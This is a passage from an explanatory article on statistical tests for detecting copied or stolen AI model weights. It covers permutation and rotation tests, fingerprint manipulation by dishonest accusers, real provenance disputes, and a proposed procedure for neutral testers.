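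This test checks only whether the two models' units line up by position more than expected by chance, and shuffled copies of one model are enough for that. Treating 99 such copies as 99 controls would be pseudoreplication if the tester wanted to know how similar independent models tend to be.

### A layer with four units

Suppose a layer has four units with one incoming weight each. The units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, few enough to try them all.

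| Model | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Squared distance from victim | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | | |
| Fine-tuned copy | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.04 | 1/24 ≈ 0.04 |
| Independent model | −1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 14.43 | 10/24 ≈ 0.42 |

The independent model has learned almost the same four units as the victim. With the best reordering, its squared distance from the victim is 0.03, less than the copy's 0.04, so a test that ignored the units' positions would rate it at least as similar to the victim as the copy is. But ten of the 24 orderings of the victim's units, counting the original, are at least as close to the independent model as the original is, so its p-value is unremarkable.

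The p-value can't go below 1/24, even for an exact copy. Drawing 99 random shuffles wouldn't help, because about four of them would restore the original order and give the same result as the original.

In real models, computing time limits how small the p-value can be, rather than the number of possible orderings. A layer in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, which can be ordered in more than 10^53,000 ways, but a p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffles and a new comparison of billions of weights after each one.

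### A faster version

To avoid the repeated shuffling, Zhu and colleagues pair each of the victim's h units with a different unit of the suspect, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. If the suspect is independent, every pairing is equally likely. If it is a copy, unit 1 will tend to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to this pattern:

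r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

where π(i) is the position of the suspect's unit that pairs with the victim's unit i. In the four-unit example, the copy has r = 1. The independent model's pairing is 3, 1, 2, 4, which gives r = 0.4.

The tester then calculates t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and looks up the p-value in a standard table. With 14,336 units, even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives t ≈ 12 and a p-value of about 10⁻³³. The conversion is approximate, and it would give the four-unit copy a p-value of zero instead of 1/24. It works well for large layers, but even there, extreme values such as 10⁻³⁰⁰ shouldn't be read literally.

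The tester can shuffle each layer separately, so for an independently trained suspect, the p-values from different layers are independent. Fisher's method combines L of them by comparing −2 Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined p-value would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

### Results on public models

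Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the 7-billion-weight Llama architecture, which descend from six separately trained base models. Of the 210 pairs, 69 are related. The test found all 69, and the p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorem predicts. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2. The last two columns give results from the faster version, applied to the weights and to the units' responses to random text.

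| Model compared with Llama 2 | Related? | Distance, 99 shuffles | Weights | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

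Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest of these cases. It descends from Llama 2 and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Its units were still in the same positions after this training.

Ranking the distance between two models' weights against the distances for shuffled copies separated every related pair from the unrelated ones. Other researchers had dismissed the distance alone as unreliable, because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the shuffles put distances from different pairs on a common scale.

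Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ when compared with Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. This is overwhelming evidence that Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B share ancestry, but not of theft, since Meta had released Llama 2 publicly.

The three tests above gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93 for the two models trained on the same text with different starting weights, across four points in training up to 18 billion tokens.

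### When the thief shuffles the copy

The guarantee only limits false positives, so the test can still miss a theft. A thief can shuffle the stolen model's units, which takes almost no compute and doesn't change the model's behaviour, and the exact test will then treat it as independent. A thief can also evade detection by multiplying one set of weights by a rotation and adjusting the others to undo its effect. The faster version of the test gave p-values from 0.24 to 0.86 on rotated copies of Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned derivatives, so it missed all three.

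Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In Llama models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and the up-projection, and any reordering has to move both together. The tester pairs the two models' units once by gate responses and once by up-projection responses, then checks whether the pairings agree. They should agree for a stolen copy even if its units have been shuffled. The second test did detect all three rotated models, with values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

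The test also works across architectures. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which of the larger model's 32 blocks the smaller model's 28 came from. If a model's layers have a different design, the tester first trains a Llama-type layer to imitate one of them. With this step, the test linked GPT-2 to a fine-tuned version of it, with a value of about 10⁻⁶¹.

No theorem supports the second test. If two independent models learned very similar units from the same data, as in the four-unit example, both pairings could match the same units, and so agree, without any copying. The main evidence against this is that the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were close to evenly spread. But those pairs involve only six base models, so they amount to fewer than 141 separate checks.

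Two other results call for some caution. The first is that the value for the pair trained on the same text fell at every checkpoint, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. This could easily be chance, but training stopped at less than 1 per cent of the tokens used to train Llama 2, and it would be worth knowing whether the decline continues.

The other is an experiment meant to show how robust the test is. Zhu and colleagues replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers in turn with a randomly initialised layer of twice the width, and trained it to imitate the original. The test still linked every new layer to Llama 2, with values of 10⁻²⁶ or less. This helps detect a thief who retrains parts of a stolen model, but it also means that a layer can acquire matching units without inheriting any weights, at least when it trains directly on the other layer's outputs.

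### Later work

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use rotations in place of shuffles. They compare the tables of vectors that two models assign to their vocabularies, and find the rotation that best aligns one table with the other. For vectors with n coordinates, they measure how close this rotation comes to a plain reordering of the coordinates with a number c, which is n for a perfect match. The p-value is then roughly

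p ≈ n! · exp(−c²/2),

where the factor n! allows for all the reorderings they could have picked. With n = 896, c has to exceed about 102 before the result means anything. When they gave the model Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary and retrained it on 12 billion tokens, c reached 326 and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

Such numbers depend on the assumption that the best rotation between two unrelated models is completely random. Zhang and Goldstein concede that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, doesn't fully respect the symmetry behind this assumption. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) adds another reason for doubt by citing evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture converge towards a shared structure. The exact test of Zhu and colleagues is less exposed to this objection because shuffling doesn't require unrelated weights to look random.

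The rotation method classified every pair correctly on a public benchmark. In an experiment with two seeds and two datasets, it found a clear match between models with the same seed and no significant match between models with different seeds, even when they had trained on the same data.

Other recent methods use scores that shuffling can't change. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling the hidden units of fine-tuned models removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from a plain comparison of weights, but changed its own score by less than one part in ten million. With such a score, shuffled copies can't replace control models because they would all score the same as the original, so the tester needs other models to set a threshold. The tester also can't assume that unrelated models will score low. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, the measure of internal similarity described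 earlier, was high even for clearly unrelated language models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the order of the training data. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a copy of the victim should assign higher probabilities to the text the victim was trained on last. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an independent model can show this pattern only by chance, so the p-value is again valid whatever data the suspect was trained on. The test doesn't require the suspect's weights. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, it gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases.

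An independent model is still useful in this test because it corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. Using one cut the number of queries by a factor of ten, and the best choice was a model trained on nearly the same data in a different order. But here the control only makes the test more sensitive, and the false positive rate is correct without it.

### Indifference to data and the loss of extraction

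The exact test can't detect extraction, even with full access to both models' weights. An extracted model learns from the victim's answers, which contain no information about the order of the victim's units because reordering the units wouldn't change the answers. If the extracted model started from its own random weights, its units line up with the victim's only by chance, and a test at the 1 per cent level flags it 1 per cent of the time, as often as it flags an independently trained model.

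If a test's false positive rate holds for any training data, it also holds when the data are the victim's answers, so the test can't reliably detect extraction. A test that does detect it must depend on some feature that models learn from those answers, and an honest model trained on similar data may share that feature. Measuring how much honest models share it requires control models.

The second test might detect extraction in some cases, since it detected layers trained to imitate other layers. But those layers learned from internal outputs, which a thief with black-box access never sees. In theory, the training-order test has a better chance, since training order can affect the victim's answers, but the signal is weak. Even when the suspect was the victim itself, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and it would presumably be lower for a model trained only on the victim's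 answers.

If the dispute is about copied weights and the suspect's weights are available, the tester can start with the exact test, which needs no control models. If the p-value is high, the tester should run the second test in case the thief shuffled the copied weights. If the accusation is distillation, a high p-value from the exact test is not evidence in the suspect's favour.

The exact test can also help testers choose controls for a distillation case by exposing undisclosed common ancestors. They can check each open-weight candidate against the others, and against the suspect if its weights are available. This would reveal a candidate fine-tuned from another model of the same architecture, but not one trained from scratch on the victim's answers.

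## Who builds the controls and who checks them

In most published designs, the accuser runs nearly all of the test. Yang, Geng and colleagues describe a dispute with only two parties, an owner and a thief. The owner trains the independent models, builds the fingerprint, queries the suspect and decides what the score means. Their design allows controls trained on "the same or similar datasets", with new seeds, new architectures or both, so the owner has a wide choice of controls.

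An owner who chooses the controls can abuse that choice by picking models that are likely to score low, such as those with distant training data, other architectures or lower accuracy. Training more controls doesn't help if the owner decides which ones to report. Suppose an owner trains 200 well-matched controls, and an independently trained suspect model ranks in the middle of them. If the owner reports only 99 controls from the lower half, the suspect scores above all of them, and the rank p-value is 0.01.

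The accused can bias the comparison too. If a thief falsely claims to have trained the victim's architecture on all the victim's public data, controls built to match that claim will be very similar to the victim's model, and the stolen copy may not stand out among them.

The accuser can also influence the result by choosing the fingerprint. Zhang and Goldstein warn that output-based tests depend heavily on the chosen prompts, which may introduce bias, and that owners may keep some prompts secret. If they do, outsiders can't check how an unrelated model would answer those prompts.

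### Fingerprints that match independent models

Liu and colleagues tested how well a dishonest accuser could support a false claim of model theft. They attacked four watermarks, dataset inference, and the fingerprint of Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum on CIFAR-10, ten categories of ImageNet, and CelebA, using 100 test inputs per claim. The accuser had data of the same kind as the suspect's, but had to finish the fingerprint before the suspect model existed and without knowing anything about that model's design.

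The dishonest accuser made inputs that independent models, not only copies, would get wrong in the same way as the accuser's model. The table shows the share of these inputs on which an independent suspect gave the same wrong label as the accuser's model, averaged over five runs. It covers the untargeted case, in which any wrong label is acceptable.

| What the suspect shared with the accuser's model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
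|---|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor data | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Architecture only | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Training data only | 99.0% | 84.6% |

With honestly made inputs, the highest-scoring independent model on CIFAR-10 had matched only 28 per cent of the Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum fingerprint. Every rate in the table exceeds the strictest of the three thresholds for that fingerprint, which was set from extracted models. The only scheme that resisted at that level was a watermark that required a 100 per cent match on both datasets.

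The attack also worked on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68.4 per cent of the inputs. In dataset-inference tests of the same service, an honest accuser got an effect of 0.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a dishonest one got 99.9. The suspect was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the accuser's materials.

In these figures, sharing the architecture raised the match rate by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21.1 on ImageNet, and sharing the data raised it by 4.7 and 12.0. The increases on CIFAR-10 had to be small because the rate was already close to 100 per cent. The accuser designed the inputs to match independent models, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to an honest fingerprint, but the direction probably does.

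Liu and colleagues did not test a suspect that shared both architecture and data, the top-left cell of the two-by-two design. Adding the two effects can't give a valid match rate for that cell, since on ImageNet the sum would be 72.6 + 21.1 + 12.0 = 105.7 per cent.

### Safeguards and their limits

A *timestamped commitment* is a code that the owner computes from the model and fingerprint and posts publicly. It reveals neither, but it exposes any later change to them. This stops an accuser from studying a competitor's model and then making a fingerprint to fit it. It doesn't stop the attack above, because the accuser in that attack committed to the fingerprint before the suspect model existed. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a timestamp.

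A judge, meaning any neutral examiner, could generate the fingerprint instead. This suits fingerprints better than watermarks because the judge needs only the finished victim model and can do it after a dispute arises. But the accuser still supplies that model and may have manipulated it during training. A cryptographic proof of honest training would rule this out, but Liu and colleagues consider the computation it requires overwhelming. A judge-made fingerprint doesn't help with dataset inference, because the test relies on the owner's training records, which the owner could have altered in advance.

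In the third safeguard, the judge secretly trains several independent models as controls, runs the accuser's fingerprint on them and rejects the claim if the fingerprint flags them all. The controls must stay secret because an accuser who learned enough about them could make a fingerprint that avoids flagging them but still flags other independent models. Liu and colleagues therefore want judges to limit the number of claims or make them costly. The safeguard also needs the timestamp, because an accuser who has already seen the suspect model can design a fingerprint that flags only that model.

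Rejecting a claim only if the fingerprint flags every secret model is too lenient. With ten secret models, a fingerprint that flags 90 per cent of independent models would flag all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time, so it would usually pass. Rejecting the claim if the fingerprint flags three or more of the ten would be better. A fingerprint with a 5 per cent false positive rate would then fail about 1 per cent of the time, and one with a 90 per cent rate would almost never pass.

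Innocent developers can also protect their own models with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

### Fixing the target in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) limits the accuser's freedom in another way. It first shows that when a test compares models' outputs, an accuser can make another kind of false claim by choosing inputs so easy that every competent model answers them with high confidence. On photographs of dogs, such inputs reduced the average distance between a source model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093 under one older method, which is below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

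In their method, the owner chooses a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a logo drawn on a 16 × 16 grid. The owner then alters a set of images until the victim's responses, converted to bits, match the pattern, and registers the model, the images and the pattern with a third party. A suspect counts as a copy if it gets less than 31.6 per cent of the bits wrong. If an independent model's bits were coin tosses, it would be counted as a copy about once in a billion tries.

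The method flagged none of 144 independent models and detected all 48 copies and derivatives. Five older output-based methods flagged between 4.0 and 39.6 per cent of the same independent models. Shao and colleagues also tried to build a fingerprint that would match independent models, but it flagged none.

The 144 comparisons all derive from only four source models. Shao and colleagues trained one for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. For each victim, the "independent" models were 36 copies and derivatives of the other three. No two source models shared both architecture and data, so the hardest case is missing here too. If we count each pairing of a victim with another source model once, there are only 12, and zero errors in 12 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 22 per cent.

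The coin-toss assumption also fails in some conditions. In one version of the method, when the tester could see only each model's top label, independent models got an average of 36.9 per cent of the bits wrong instead of the expected 50. None of them crossed the threshold, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to them.

Shao and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes false claims harder because inputs aimed at a particular wrong answer transfer less well between models. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet when the suspect shared neither architecture nor data. Inputs aimed at a chosen label matched 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for untargeted ones. Shao and colleagues' method requires matching a 256-bit pattern, which is a different task, so these results don't refute it. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that it resists false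 claims, and that the registry it relies on doesn't exist yet.

### Three disputes over similarity evidence

On 1 January 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a language model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model, were 96.8 per cent similar. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme for models built from scratch.

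The next day Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, as Digital Today reported, and streamed the session online. The accuser apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further.

Sionic AI then published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which adds the controls that the accusation needed. Microsoft's Phi, an independent model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with both Solar and GLM. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, so even unrelated sets point in nearly the same direction. For two unrelated sets with mean m and standard deviation s, the cosine is roughly

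m² / (m² + s²),

which is 0.99 if s is a tenth of m. After Sionic AI subtracted each set's mean, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, and Phi's correlation with either was about 0.02. GLM and INTELLECT-3, a model fine-tuned from it, still had a correlation of almost 1.

One control was enough to discredit the original score, but an accusation would need many more. Sionic AI doesn't treat the new result as proof of independence, because LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of a model this size.

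Huawei faced a similar accusation in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI said the company's Pangu Pro model copied Alibaba's Qwen. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters and pointed to copyright notices naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder noted that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

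The significance of 0.927 depends on the scores of unrelated models with similar designs. The notices suggest that Huawei reused some code, but a developer can reuse open-source code and still train its own weights.

A Chinese court has ruled on such evidence. Douyin released a filter in June 2020 that turns faces into comic characters, and its competitor Yiruike released a similar one seven weeks later. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court upheld a ruling against Yiruike in March 2025, under unfair-competition law rather than copyright law. According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from Beijing's office for law-based governance, experts compared the two models and found close matches in their structure, the data in their convolutional layers and even the flaws in their images. Yiruike said that an outside company had developed its model independently,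 but produced no valid training records. It had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 in costs.

The court weighed the model comparison together with Yiruike's opportunity to copy and the evidence of independent development, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The court found copying highly probable and held the lack of contrary evidence against Yiruike. The Beijing casebook also warns that similarity arising from public techniques can be lawful. Control models could have shown how much similarity to expect from such techniques, but the experts compared only the two disputed models.

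### A procedure for a contested case

In the following procedure, a neutral tester makes the main decisions. The procedure assumes that each developer registers a timestamped commitment to each model when releasing it, and keeps its training logs, checkpoints and data records.

1. **The owner states the claim.** The owner says whether it alleges copied weights, extraction or data theft, how it came to suspect this model and how many others it tested. It gives the tester the registered model, along with its architecture, training data and settings.
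2. **The accused describes its model in confidence.** It gives the tester the architecture, any base model, the data sources and the training settings. The tester checks them against records, because a false description would produce the wrong controls. If the accused refuses, the tester covers every lawful combination that might describe the model.
3. **The tester builds the fingerprint.** The tester applies a published method to the registered victim. To prevent either side from steering the random choices, each submits a sealed number, and the tester uses the sum of the two as the seed.
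4. **The tester chooses and trains the controls.** They match the accused's verified description, and each side may propose additions. The tester reports every control, including any it excludes and the reason. If retraining is too costly, each side nominates public models and the tester runs the comparison with both lists. If the verdict depends on the list, the result is inconclusive.
5. **The tester fixes everything before querying the suspect.** This includes the inputs, the scoring method, the number of queries, the threshold rule and the control scores. The tester posts a commitment to all of them, then checks the fingerprint on secret held-out controls.
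6. **The tester queries the suspect.** The tester uses both a deposited copy and an ordinary customer account, in case the accused has deposited a different model from the one it sells. Both sides then receive all the inputs, answers and scores.

A borderline score falls near the top of the control range, or between the controls and the known copies. More queries may not settle the case, so the tester turns to records from both sides. The owner can produce query logs that link the accused's accounts to large-scale collection of answers. The accused can produce data licences, computing bills, training logs and checkpoints. The tester can restart training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next.

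Even detailed training records can be false. Liu and colleagues discuss *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves intermediate models and the data used between them so that a judge can replay the training. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can forge such a record with less computation than the original training took. Records held by outsiders, such as a cloud provider's invoices or a data vendor's contracts, are harder to fake later.

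Missing records should count against the accused developer only if the suspect model first scores well above properly matched controls. Otherwise an accuser could use badly chosen controls to shift the burden of proof, and a small developer that trained its model honestly but kept poor records could lose.
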